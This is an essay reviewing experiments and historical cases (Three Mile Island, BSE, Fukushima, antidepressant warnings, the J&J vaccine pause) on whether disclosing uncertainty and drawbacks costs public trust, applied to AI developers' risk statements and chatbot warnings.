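The ambulance company can still follow the airlines' example by leaving the fault off its billboards, where nobody could explain it properly, and having the software transfer callers with slurred speech to a human. But it should publish the 1 in 1,000 figure where residents and journalists can find it, before the first misplaced call.

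## Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

The ambulance company isn't sure of its "1 in 1,000" figure. Suppose the figure comes from a test in which the software put 20 of 20,000 urgent calls into the slow queue. Software with a true error rate from about 0.6 to 1.5 in 1,000 could easily have made 20 mistakes in that test. The company can print this range beside the figure, write that the true rate may be somewhat higher or lower, or print the figure alone.

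People who want to give the public numbers would print the range. Those who want to address distrust first would also admit the uncertainty, because hiding it will look dishonest later. Those who prefer to say less expect residents to see any such admission as incompetence, a fear many professionals share. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, note that journalists often leave scientific uncertainty out of their stories and that doctors are reluctant to discuss it with patients.

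Early experiments had mixed results. In the 1990s, Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic studied how people react when an agency gives a range for an environmental health risk. Some people took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, and others took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In 1995 they wrote that an impression of honesty "did not seem to offset concerns about the agency's competence". *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports that in Johnson and Slovic's 1998 work, a range made the source seem more honest to most participants and less honest to a small group.

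A reader can believe that an agency is honest and still doubt its figure, so later researchers asked separately about trust in the figure and trust in its source.

### Ranges and vague words

In the first of four online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues gave 1,122 people a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group read only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also read a range, which for unemployment was 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read the single figure and a statement that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". All participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

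| Average rating | Figure alone | Figure and range | Figure and vague sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain, but its effect on trust in the number was small enough to be due to chance, and it left trust in the writers almost unchanged. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by a full point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point.

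Both additions described the same estimate. The limits of the unemployment range were within 5% of the central figure, but people who read only the vague sentence had to guess how far off that figure might be, and they seem to have guessed too high. Patients similarly overestimate the risk of a side effect described as "rare".

In the second experiment, the researchers varied the amount of uncertainty by halving or doubling the range, and by changing "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". Neither change reliably affected how uncertain the number seemed. Readers noticed that there was a range but not how wide it was, perhaps because they couldn't tell whether 70,000 unemployed people either way is a lot. The ambulance company could avoid this problem by adding that its range means about 12 to 30 misplaced calls a year in the third city.

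In the third experiment, about 1,200 people each read one of eight versions of a news story saying unemployment had fallen by 116,000. The range was now very wide, from 17,000 to 215,000. Printing it after the figure still didn't reliably reduce trust in the number, but writing it as "±99,000" or giving the range without the central figure did. No version reduced trust in the civil servants responsible for the figure, compared with giving the figure alone.

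One version said only that unemployment had fallen by "an estimated 116,000". Its readers thought the number was just as certain as other readers did when "estimated" was left out. A company that writes "an estimated 1 in 1,000" can claim to have disclosed the uncertainty, even though few readers will notice it.

People might react more strongly when they already disagree about a subject, so the fourth experiment tested immigration figures on about 1,050 people from across the UK. Those who disliked immigration trusted the figures and the civil servants less to begin with, but the added uncertainty affected their trust no differently from anyone else's. Again, the vague sentence reduced trust in the number, the range didn't reliably do so, and neither affected trust in the civil servants.

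To combine the four experiments, the researchers used a measure called Cohen's *d*. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. Compared with a figure alone, the effects were:

| Addition | Effect on trust in the number | Effect on trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Vague sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 |

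If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.15 means that a randomly chosen reader who saw the range has about a 54% chance of trusting the number less than a randomly chosen reader who saw the figure alone. The chance would be 50% if there were no effect, and it is about 65% for a *d* of −0.55.

In October 2019 the researchers also ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of a story about unemployment answered a short survey. The story gave the rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

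The result held on a real news site, which is reassuring, but the BBC test didn't include the vague sentence that had lowered trust online. The BBC readers also started with a high opinion of the statisticians, rating their trustworthiness at about 5.3 out of 7. An AI company making claims about its own product has a commercial interest that government statisticians reporting unemployment don't have, so it probably can't count on that much goodwill.

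### Which loss of trust matters

Losing some trust in a number can be an improvement. Someone who thought officials count every unemployed person should become less sure of the unemployment figure when she learns it could be tens of thousands too high. Van der Bles and colleagues similarly call it reasonable for people to adjust their trust in a number when they learn how much it could vary. But an honest admission gives people no reason to think worse of whoever made it, so a fall in trust in the source is a better sign that a message has failed.

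The largest test of both kinds of trust took place during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Kerr and colleagues told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who catch the disease need hospital care. Some also read that the range was 10% to 34%, and others read the vague sentence. On a seven-point scale, the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 points and the vague sentence reduced it by 0.26. The vague sentence also reduced trust in the source by 0.12 points, while the range reduced it by 0.06, a drop that could be due to chance.

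These effects are tiny, and the researchers could detect them only because the sample was large. The top of the range was also twice the central figure, so people can apparently read that a danger may be twice as bad as estimated without thinking much less of the source.

In a second experiment, uncertainty about the future affected trust in much the same way as uncertainty about the present, even though nobody can know the future. The 2,309 British adults in the experiment read either the current number of daily deaths from COVID-19 or a forecast for the following week. The current figure was 555, with a range of 439 to 698. The forecast was 591, with a range of 371 to 1,081. In both cases, the vague sentence lowered trust in the number, the range didn't, and neither affected trust in the source.

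However, people in this experiment who read the range did not think the number was any less certain than people who saw the figure alone did. They may have taken the range as a sign of careful work, or they may have skipped the brackets it was in. If they skipped it, they kept their trust only because they did not take in the uncertainty. A developer that tests its own wording should therefore ask readers what the highest plausible figure is, as well as whether they trust the number.

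Admitting uncertainty did not increase trust in either experiment, so companies shouldn't expect it to. Kerr and colleagues cite other studies, of earthquake and climate projections, in which some ways of admitting uncertainty did raise trust. They also describe an experiment by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner in which people who read a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who read a single number. Kreps and Kriner asked about scientists in general, while Kerr and colleagues asked about the people responsible for the figure, which may partly explain the difference.

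The wording of a hedge may matter too. In one experiment, people trusted officials less when the officials said they were "not exactly sure" how effective a flu vaccine would be. In another, a warning that an estimate of British GDP would probably be revised as new information arrived had no effect on trust in its source. Perhaps the GDP warning did not reduce trust because it gave a reason for the uncertainty, which the vaccine statement did not. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in subject and method.

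### Admitting that the evidence is weak

The ambulance company's range doesn't account for accents the company hasn't tested. Researchers call uncertainty about a number "direct" and uncertainty about the evidence behind it "indirect". Most experiments on ranges tested only the direct kind. AI developers also need to know about the indirect kind, because they may have to write that their knowledge of their worst risks is weak.

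Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, tested this in two large randomised trials about COVID-19. In the first, people read an estimate of how well eye protection prevents infection, with a statement that the evidence was of high or low quality. Those told the quality was low trusted the information less, thought eye protection was less effective and were less inclined to wear it.

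That is a sensible response. A developer that calls its evidence weak should expect readers to rely less on its estimate, and should worry more if they don't. But while people who distrust a claim that eye protection works will presumably think it works less well, people who distrust a claim that a danger is small may think the danger is larger, or much larger if the claim came from a company. The trial doesn't show how much larger they would think it is. Readers may also react differently when expert disagreement is the reason the evidence is weak.

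### Telling people about drawbacks

A company may be quite sure of a fact that people won't like. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when health authorities disclose such facts. The experiments had more than 13,000 participants, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*.

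Being open about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to accept the vaccine, and it reduced trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

A reasonable argument for saying less is that trust in the authorities doesn't protect anybody from a virus. If people refuse a good vaccine because they are told of a small drawback, candour may lead to deaths, as it may have led to unwanted pregnancies in the pill scare of 1995. But if the drawback is serious, some of those who refuse are making the right choice, so acceptance rates alone aren't enough to judge whether candour did harm.

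In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022), Kerr, Schneider and colleagues tested all five of Blastland and colleagues' rules for evidence communication at once. In the first of two experiments, 1,959 unvaccinated British adults under 50 read one of two texts about COVID-19 vaccines. The persuasive text, which the researchers adapted from the National Health Service's website, urged people to get vaccinated and called the vaccines "safe and effective". The balanced text treated vaccination as the reader's choice. It reported results from a trial and how common the side effects were, said that nobody knew how long immunity would last, and corrected likely misunderstandings.

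In the second experiment, 1,034 British adults read about a proposal for a new nuclear power station. The persuasive text came from government policy documents. The balanced one also covered drawbacks, uncertainties and the quality of the evidence. None of the texts named its source.

| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | Persuasive text | Balanced text |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine information | 5.28 | 5.39 |
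| People who produced it | 5.16 | 5.28 |
| Nuclear information | 4.70 | 4.92 |
| People who produced it | 4.35 | 4.63 |

The vaccine differences could be due to chance. The nuclear ones probably aren't, although they are small (a *d* of about 0.2).

People's earlier opinions help to explain why the results differed between the two topics. In both experiments, sceptical readers trusted the balanced text more than the persuasive one, while supporters trusted both about equally. The vaccine experiment had fewer sceptics, because most participants already thought the vaccines were safe and effective. The keenest 14% of them trusted the persuasive text slightly more. The sceptics' response to balance is encouraging for AI developers, who face many sceptics.

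People who read the persuasive nuclear text supported the new power station more than those who read the balanced text, even though they trusted what they read less. The vaccine texts made no difference to people's willingness to be vaccinated. Nobody asked the nuclear readers for their opinion of the station beforehand, so we can't tell whether the persuasive text raised support or the balanced text lowered it. Either way, a company that judges its messages by how many people come to support its product will be tempted to choose the less trusted version.

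The experiments tested several changes together, so they can't show how much admitting uncertainty contributed. All the persuasive texts were also in favour of the vaccine or the power station. No participant read a one-sided warning, which might have produced a different result.

Some people say that missing information put them off. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% of them said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 61% felt key facts were missing, including uncertainties and harms. This is much weaker evidence than an experiment, because people often don't know what changed their minds, and someone who dislikes vaccines has a reason to blame officials.

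### When a confident claim turns out to be wrong

Giving a single figure does little harm to trust in its source while everyone still believes the figure. To find out what happens after that, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 British adults in November 2020 to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*).

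Half the participants read a confident announcement that the vaccine was 60% effective, would significantly reduce infections and would allow the government to lift its restrictions. The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. The two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated, although the researchers had expected the cautious announcement to do worse at this point.

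Both groups then read that the most reliable research put the vaccine's effectiveness nearer to 40%. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had read the confident announcement, leaving a gap of *d* = 0.34. That group's willingness to be vaccinated also fell further, but the remaining difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

The new figure was outside the range, so the cautious representative had been wrong too. Perhaps the range had prepared people for a correction even though it was too narrow. But the cautious representative also said that the government might not know everything yet, and made weaker promises about infections and restrictions. Any of these differences could have protected the representative's reputation.

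Batteux and colleagues describe similar results from other fields. After a terrorist attack, people blamed intelligence forecasters less if they had admitted uncertainty. When financial forecasts proved wrong, people lost more trust in forecasters who hadn't admitted uncertainty, although investors didn't withdraw their money. A study of geological hazards found no such difference after an unlikely event.

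This benefit could be especially useful to AI developers, whose claims go out of date quickly. The ambulance company can expect the same benefit. If the software puts 35 urgent calls into the slow queue during its first year in the third city, residents who read only "about 20" will have more reason to feel misled than those who read "probably 12 to 30, and possibly more, because we haven't tested your accents".

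### Warnings for people who use chatbots

Companies that offer chatbots often print a line such as "AI can make mistakes" below the conversation. This line is even less informative than the vague sentence in the earlier experiments, because it doesn't indicate which mistakes to expect or how often. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with fuller warnings in an experiment with 500 American adults.

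A control group of 116 people saw only the one-line disclaimer. The other 384 first went through a set of cards. Each card described one risk, showed a health conversation in which a chatbot answered badly, and explained what was wrong with the answer. Some people got cards about general chatbot risks, and others got cards about risks to health. Roughly half of the sets also explained how chatbots produce their answers. Everyone then read the same five conversations, about diabetes, depression, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating.

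On a five-point scale, trust in chatbots for health information averaged 3.13 in the control group and 2.73 among people who had seen the cards (*d* = −0.45). The health cards lowered trust more than the general cards. Explaining how chatbots work made no reliable difference.

The cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.97 in the control group and 3.85 among those who saw the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. Many people wrote that they would be more careful and check important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how. A more useful card might tell people to check a medicine's dose against the leaflet in the box or ask a pharmacist.

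The effect also depended on what people wanted to use the chatbot for. After seeing the cards, they were less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and for help living with an impairment. For companionship, they preferred the chatbot whether or not they had seen the cards.

The researchers think the cards corrected excessive trust. In the control group, people who scored lowest on a two-question quiz about AI trusted chatbots most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards brought low scorers' trust closer to that of high scorers. The researchers' interpretation is plausible, but knowing more about AI doesn't guarantee the right amount of trust, and the study didn't compare anyone's trust with how often chatbots answer health questions correctly.

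The cards could also have alarmed people. They showed one bad answer after another without saying how common such answers are, so a reader might conclude that chatbots are nearly always wrong. One participant wrote that AI "can not be trusted", and another thought an example about privacy showed a chatbot retrieving a real person's medical records. Adding a rate, such as the number of bad answers in 1,000 typical questions, would make such mistakes less likely, but only if someone had measured it for the version people were using.

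Zhou and colleagues also review earlier attempts to stop people from relying on AI too much. Showing users how confident the system is can help them match their trust to its accuracy more closely, but explaining its answers has tended to make people rely on it more without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The experiment measured trust in chatbots, not in the companies that make them. Someone who reads an honest card may trust the product less but its maker more, just as openness about vaccines lowered acceptance but raised trust in the authorities. A developer that measured only trust in its product would see only the drop and might withdraw a good warning.

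### An experiment for AI developers

The messages in most of these experiments came from governments or scientists, or had no named source. People may be less forgiving when a company admits uncertainty about a product it sells, or more forgiving because the admission could hurt its sales. Most participants also answered within minutes of reading a single message, so we know little about what they believed a month later.

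The topics were also easier to measure than a catastrophe that has never happened, for which an honest range may be enormous. The upper limit was about 13 times the lower one in the unemployment story, but it is 100 times the lower one in the imaginary developer's estimate of the pathogen risk (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000). Readers might well conclude from such a wide range that the developer has no idea how large the risk is.

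Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read one of three statements about the pathogen risk:

- The chance is 1 in 10,000.
- The chance is 1 in 10,000, and the range is 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.
- The chance is 1 in 10,000, but it could be somewhat higher or lower.

Half of each group would read that the statement came from the developer, and the other half that it came from a government institute. Everyone would then say how likely they think the harm is, what the highest plausible figure is, how much they trust the number and its source, and whether the developer should release the model. Without the questions about likelihood, the researchers couldn't tell honest reassurance from over-reassurance.

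A month later, the researchers would tell all participants that a larger laboratory trial had changed the estimate. Half would read that the new estimate was 1 in 2,000, inside the original range, and half that it was 1 in 200, well outside it. Everyone would then answer the same questions again. This would show whether giving a range protects trust in a company only when the later estimate falls inside that range.

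The experiment would need about 2,100 people in each group, or 12,600 across all six, to have a 90% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.1 between two groups. That total is close to the number in the Danish and American vaccine experiments. The range might reduce trust in the developer and the institute by different amounts, but an experiment of this size could reliably detect that difference only if it were about 0.14 or more. The follow-up would need extra people, because it splits each group in two and some participants won't come back.

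People may also treat an invented company more kindly than a real one. A developer could check this by randomly showing visitors to its website different summaries of the same system card, as the BBC did with versions of its unemployment story. An outside body should run the test and commit in advance to publishing the results, because the developer would have good reason to withhold them if people trusted it most when it gave only the bare figure.

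## What happened when institutions reassured and when they warned

Institutions face the consequences of their public statements for years, unlike researchers who write messages for experiments. Institutions disagree about which mistake is worse. Some fear another panic like the one over the contraceptive pill in 1995, while others fear that people will discover an old assurance was false.

Famous cases are hard to interpret because a disaster makes people angry whatever anyone said beforehand. It helps to separate what an institution knew, what it told people and what happened next, and then to ask how much of that would have happened anyway.

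### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and much of the core melted. Engineers learned how much only years later, when they put a camera inside the reactor.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, had "consistently asserted the overall safety of the plant" before the accident. The company had also listed the reactor's difficulties in weekly press releases, but local journalists didn't pursue them and often didn't understand them. Regular disclosure can therefore still leave a plant's neighbours over-reassured.

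During the first three days of the Three Mile Island accident, Metropolitan Edison lost its credibility with journalists and with state and local officials. The commission that investigated the accident partly blamed the company's slowness to confirm "pessimistic" news. But official sources were also often confused or ignorant of the facts, so some of the false reassurance was honest error. Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, decided not to comment, even when its managers believed that others were misinforming the public.

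On the third day, the governor and the White House agreed that Harold Denton of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would make all statements from the site about the plant's condition. This brought some order, but nobody was responsible for collecting the figures on radiation outside the plant, which the neighbours needed most.

Most of the radiation stayed inside. The commission concluded that the release would have a negligible effect on physical health and that the main health effect was mental stress. The neighbours had been fairly safe from radiation, but by then many of them had little reason to believe the company about it.

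*Technical Staff Analysis Report on Behavioral Effects* (Dohrenwend, Dohrenwend and colleagues, 1979) combined surveys of about 2,500 people. It estimated that the accident had left about 10% of household heads within 20 miles severely demoralised, on top of the roughly 15% who would be at any time. The demoralisation faded quickly, and by July most people were much less worried that the radiation had harmed their health. Distrust of the government and the utilities fell after April but then stayed roughly level through the summer, apparently above the national average.

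Teenagers' distress also fell, from about 3.25 on a five-point scale during the accident to about 2 in the following weeks. Assurances from the authorities may have helped, as the researchers thought, but two months without a further disaster might have calmed the teenagers just as well. The researchers also questioned them only once, in late May, and asked them to remember how they had felt.

These surveys can't show how much of the distrust came from what the company said. Nobody had questioned the same people before the accident, and the April sample had only 50 members. Mothers of young children near the plant distrusted the authorities more than mothers in Wilkes-Barre, about 90 miles away, but either the accident or the poor communication could explain the difference, since the Wilkes-Barre mothers had experienced neither. The loss of credibility with officials and journalists is easier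 to attribute to Metropolitan Edison's statements, because both groups were relying on those statements hour by hour.

### British beef

Vets identified BSE, a fatal brain disease, in British cattle in 1986. In 1989 a government working party judged the risk to people remote, and the government banned the cattle parts most likely to carry infection, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food. The disease then turned up in other animals, including a pet cat. The Caterer's *Conservatives misjudged risks of BSE* reports that this spread had raised concern about human infection since 1990, but the government kept insisting until 1996 that beef was safe.

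Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary who had defended the pill warning in October 1995, said a few weeks later that there was "no conceivable risk from beef". On 20 March 1996 he told Parliament that BSE had probably infected people. The human form of the disease has since killed 178 people in Britain. In 2000 Dorrell said he had been wrong to say there was no conceivable risk, according to BBC News' *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000).

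He was responding to the report of a two-and-a-half-year inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips. The inquiry found that ministers had not lied. They had believed that the risk was remote and had been "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction", as quoted in The Caterer. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says* reports that they also wanted to protect beef exports. The Independent quotes the inquiry as saying that officials felt "in their heart of hearts" that "it would never happen."

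The inquiry's criticism of the chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, shows how a statement can mislead even if the person making it believes it. Acheson told the public that beef was safe. The Telegraph reports that he didn't explain that he thought so only because slaughterhouses were removing the parts that might be infective. Someone who hears "beef is safe" will assume that it is safe even if slaughterhouses don't remove those parts properly.

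According to the findings read into Hansard (2000), the government had not told the people who carried out and enforced the precautions, including slaughterhouse workers, that BSE might be a danger to humans. They could easily have taken the rules for just another cattle regulation. In 1995, inspectors making unannounced visits found pieces of spinal cord on carcasses that slaughterhouses had passed as fit to eat. It is impossible to say how many infections this caused, but it is the clearest way the reassurance itself could have hurt someone.

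Much of the other harm would have happened anyway. Nothing ministers said later could have stopped people catching the disease before 1986. The news of March 1996 would have stopped many people buying beef however candid the government had been, and the European Union banned British beef exports because of the disease. The inquiry also gave the government credit for its main policy decisions, which had protected millions of people.

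The inquiry concluded that the public felt betrayed and had less confidence in official statements about risk. It based this conclusion on testimony and events rather than measurement, but the conclusion is hard to doubt. Phillips recommended openness about risks even when they seem unlikely, and thought an advisory committee should never soften its assessment for fear of alarming people.

The government had over-reassured the public about BSE as early as 1990, judged by whether people's beliefs fit the evidence. Its ban on offal was a precaution against possible human infection, but its statements left people thinking that scientists had ruled this out. The public would still have been over-reassured if BSE had never infected anybody, but there would have been no inquiry to point this out.

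### TEPCO before the tsunami

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. The Tokyo Electric Power Company, or TEPCO, had assessed the plant for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. It had also made a trial calculation of 15.7 metres but had not acted on it.

TEPCO at first said that nobody could have foreseen such a wave. In October 2012 an internal task force led by its president, Naomi Hirose, reversed this position. TEPCO (2012) said that it could have acted on the tsunami evaluations it already had, but had feared that disclosing its studies of tsunami risk would lead to an immediate shutdown of the plant.

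The company had also stopped adding protection against severe accidents in 2002. The task force listed six underlying causes, and three of them were fears about how other people would react:

- Admitting that the plant needed more protection might expose the company to lawsuits.
- New safety measures might make local people and the wider public more anxious, and strengthen the anti-nuclear movement.
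- The company might have to shut its plants until the measures were ready.

Managers also believed that severe accidents were very unlikely in Japan, staff had too much paperwork, and the organisation was poor at proposing quick improvements.

A company that has told its neighbours a plant is safe may find it awkward to make the plant safer, because the neighbours will ask why it needs to. The ambulance company could face the same problem. If it advertises that its software never misses an emergency, sending callers with slurred speech to a human will look like an admission that the software does miss some, and its marketing staff may want to delay the change until after the contract is renewed.

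This damage is worse than lost trust because it happens while everyone still believes the assurance. But the evidence is TEPCO's account of its own motives, written after the event to support a programme of reform. The same document gives several more ordinary reasons for the failure, so TEPCO might have built its wall too low even if it had been entirely candid. The staff relied too heavily on an engineering society's method and had only a few centuries of tsunami records. They also thought 5.7 metres gave them a wide margin, because it was nearly double the highest wave on record there, 3.1 metres in 1960.

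As a remedy, TEPCO's task force proposed telling people more. It wanted the company to publish and update a map of the ways a reactor core could be damaged, and to send staff to local people's homes to discuss the risks.

### Avoiding the word "meltdown"

In the first days of the Fukushima accident, TEPCO's vice president, Sakae Muto, spoke publicly of the "possibility of meltdown", but he stopped on 14 March. Three lawyers the company later appointed to investigate found that its president, Masataka Shimizu, had sent him an instruction during a news conference not to use the word. For two months the company used the term "core damage" instead.

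TEPCO's internal manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5% of the fuel in the core, according to *TEPCO head blamed for late mention of 'meltdown'*. Nuclear Engineering International reports that staff who followed the manual could have established within three days that a meltdown had happened. TEPCO did not use the word until May, after a computer simulation showed that nearly all the fuel in one reactor had melted and fallen to the bottom of its containment vessel.

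The lawyers reported in June 2016 that the company had broken no law. According to The Japan Times (2016), they thought it highly likely that the government had pressured Shimizu, but they had no direct evidence. The South China Morning Post's *Former Japanese official denies pressuring power company not to use the word* reports that Yukio Edano, a senior official at the time, denied that he or the prime minister had done so. Hirose accepted the lawyers' other findings and told reporters, "I would say it was a coverup," according to the Toronto Star's *Japanese utility admits to ‘coverup’ during Fukushima nuclear meltdown* (2016). TEPCO (2016) apologised in a press release but added that the shortcomings "do not represent the TEPCO of today".

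TEPCO's ban on the word "meltdown" does not appear to have physically harmed anyone. By the evening of 12 March, two days before the company issued the instruction, the government had ordered people within 20 kilometres to leave. TEPCO could not fairly have defended the ban by saying that it couldn't see inside the reactors and didn't want to guess, because its vice president had already been telling journalists that a meltdown was possible. The ban made the company's public statements less accurate than its own staff's understanding. It delayed TEPCO's admission of the meltdowns by about two months, and the company had to apologise for it five years later.

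### The warning on antidepressants

Warnings can also do damage, but it is usually harder to see. On 15 October 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered makers of antidepressants to print a boxed warning, its most serious kind, about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents.

The US Food and Drug Administration pooled 24 short trials of antidepressants with more than 4,400 young patients. About 4% of those on antidepressants reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on placebo. Nobody in the trials killed themselves. The boxed warning on antidepressants included all of these findings and an instruction to watch patients closely when they started treatment. In 2007 the agency extended the warning to people aged 18 to 24 and added that depression itself raises the risk of suicide.

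In *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage* (2014), Christine Lu, Stephen Soumerai and colleagues studied the records of 11 American health plans, which covered about 1.1 million adolescents and 1.4 million young adults. They extended the trend in prescriptions from before the warnings and compared it with actual prescriptions afterwards.

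By the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use among adolescents was 31% below projection, and poisonings with psychotropic drugs (drugs that act on the mind) were 22% above projection. Among young adults, use was 24% below projection and poisonings were 34% above. In absolute terms, about 7 fewer adolescents per 1,000 were taking antidepressants, and there were about 2 more poisonings per 100,000 adolescents and 4 more per 100,000 young adults. Deaths by suicide did not change.

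These results depend on the projection. Prescriptions had been rising fast before the warnings, and if they were about to level off anyway, the study's estimate of the fall caused by the warnings is too high. The order also came two weeks after Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx, when Americans had other reasons to worry about their medicines.

The use of poisonings as a measure attracted more criticism. Lu and colleagues wanted to count suicide attempts, but American insurance records often don't show whether an injury was deliberate, so they counted poisonings instead. Catherine Barber and two colleagues at Harvard objected that this measure misses most suicide attempts and includes some accidents. They pointed out that national surveys and hospital data, which record self-harm more directly, showed no similar rise. The number of poisonings may also change for unrelated reasons, for example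 if more young people have stimulants in the house.

Studies of deaths have a similar problem with timing. In 2007 Robert Gibbons and colleagues linked the warnings to a 14% rise in American youth suicides between 2003 and 2004, but most of the fall in prescriptions came after that rise and so can't have caused it.

Soumerai, Lu and colleagues reviewed the literature in *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024). They found 34 studies and kept the 11 with the strongest designs. In these studies, depression visits, diagnoses and treatment fell after the warnings, while poisonings and suicides rose. The warnings were meant to bring about closer monitoring of patients, but the one study that measured monitoring found no increase. The reviewers concluded that the boxed warning had probably done more harm than good.

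Two of the reviewers had led the study that Barber criticised, so their review of it isn't independent. The evidence that young people got less treatment is strong, because many studies with different data found it. Whether any of them died as a result is much less certain. The review's most awkward finding for the agency is that monitoring did not increase, since the benefit of the warning depended on that increase.

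### The pause in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

On 13 April 2021, American health agencies recommended that clinics stop giving Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine while they investigated a rare kind of blood clot. The agencies publicly reported 6 known cases, all in women under 50, among more than 6.8 million people vaccinated. They also listed the symptoms that recently vaccinated people should watch for, and told doctors not to treat these clots with heparin, the usual drug, because it could make them worse.

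By the end of the ten-day pause, the agencies had found 15 cases of clotting, 3 of them fatal, among about 8 million people. The rate was about 7 per million for women aged 18 to 49 and about 1 per million for older women. The agencies lifted the pause and added a warning. In 2022, after 60 cases and 9 deaths, the Food and Drug Administration limited the vaccine to adults who couldn't or wouldn't take a different one. The clots were a real danger, and the agencies had been right to investigate them.

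The share of Americans who thought this vaccine was safe fell from 52% just before the announcement to 37% just after, according to YouGov. In a poll later that month by KFF, a health policy organisation, 46% were confident that the vaccine was safe, compared with 69% for each of its two competitors.

It is less clear whether the pause stopped people getting vaccinated at all. In the same KFF poll, about one in five unvaccinated adults said the news had changed their mind about COVID-19 vaccines. But the share of all adults who had been vaccinated or wanted a vaccine as soon as possible rose from 61% in March to 64% in April, and the share who would definitely refuse stayed at 13%.

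The dose figures are just as ambiguous. The country was giving about 3.4 million doses a day when the pause began and about 2 million a month later. The number would probably have fallen that spring even without the pause, though nobody knows by how much. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine made up less than 5% of the doses given before the pause, and by 19 April every adult was eligible and the keenest people had already had their first dose.

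The results conflict partly because the questions differ. Someone who loses confidence in one brand can book an appointment for another, so a poll can show less confidence in the first brand while the number of vaccinated people stays the same. Someone who never meant to be vaccinated could also now give the pause as a reason. Some people missed a vaccine because clinics for homeless or rural patients had relied on the one that needed only a single visit, and had to cancel appointments when it was paused. A warning alone would have avoided those cancellations.

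### When reassurance fails and when warnings do harm

In all three cases of reassurance, events contradicted what the institution had said. Reassurance generally damages trust only when it turns out to be wrong. Few people outside TEPCO had any reason to resent its statements about Fukushima on 10 March 2011, the day before the tsunami.

Too much reassurance can compromise safety before it damages public trust. Slaughterhouse workers didn't know why they were cutting out spinal cords, and TEPCO put off protecting its reactors, while the public still believed the reassurances. An institution that waits for a scandal before deciding it has over-reassured people will be too late to prevent the harm.

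The three warnings don't fit a common explanation of why warnings do harm as well as one might expect. According to that explanation, warnings do harm because they mention a danger without giving its size or saying what to do.

| Warning | Size of the risk | Advice | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive pill, 1995 | "Double" | Keep taking it until you have seen a doctor | Older pills |
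| Antidepressants, 2004 | 4% compared with 2% | Watch patients closely | Talking therapy, often expensive or hard to get |
| Vaccine pause, 2021 | 6 cases in 6.8 million people | Look out for certain symptoms | Two other free vaccines |

All three warnings came with advice, and all but the pill warning gave a usable number. The antidepressant warning had the numbers and the advice on the packet and in the doctor's reference book, but treatment still fell. Perhaps few parents saw the numbers, because they heard about the warning from headlines. The advice also did little good if doctors didn't follow it.

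What people did instead seems to matter at least as much. A teenager who stops taking an antidepressant and gets no other help still has depression, and a woman who stops the pill without replacing it may get pregnant, but someone who turns down one COVID-19 vaccine can get another the same week. On this view, a warning is most dangerous when it makes people give up something that protects them without replacing it. Three cases that differ in many other ways can't establish this, but it would explain why the vaccine pause frightened people about one product without clearly lowering the number who wanted to be vaccinated.

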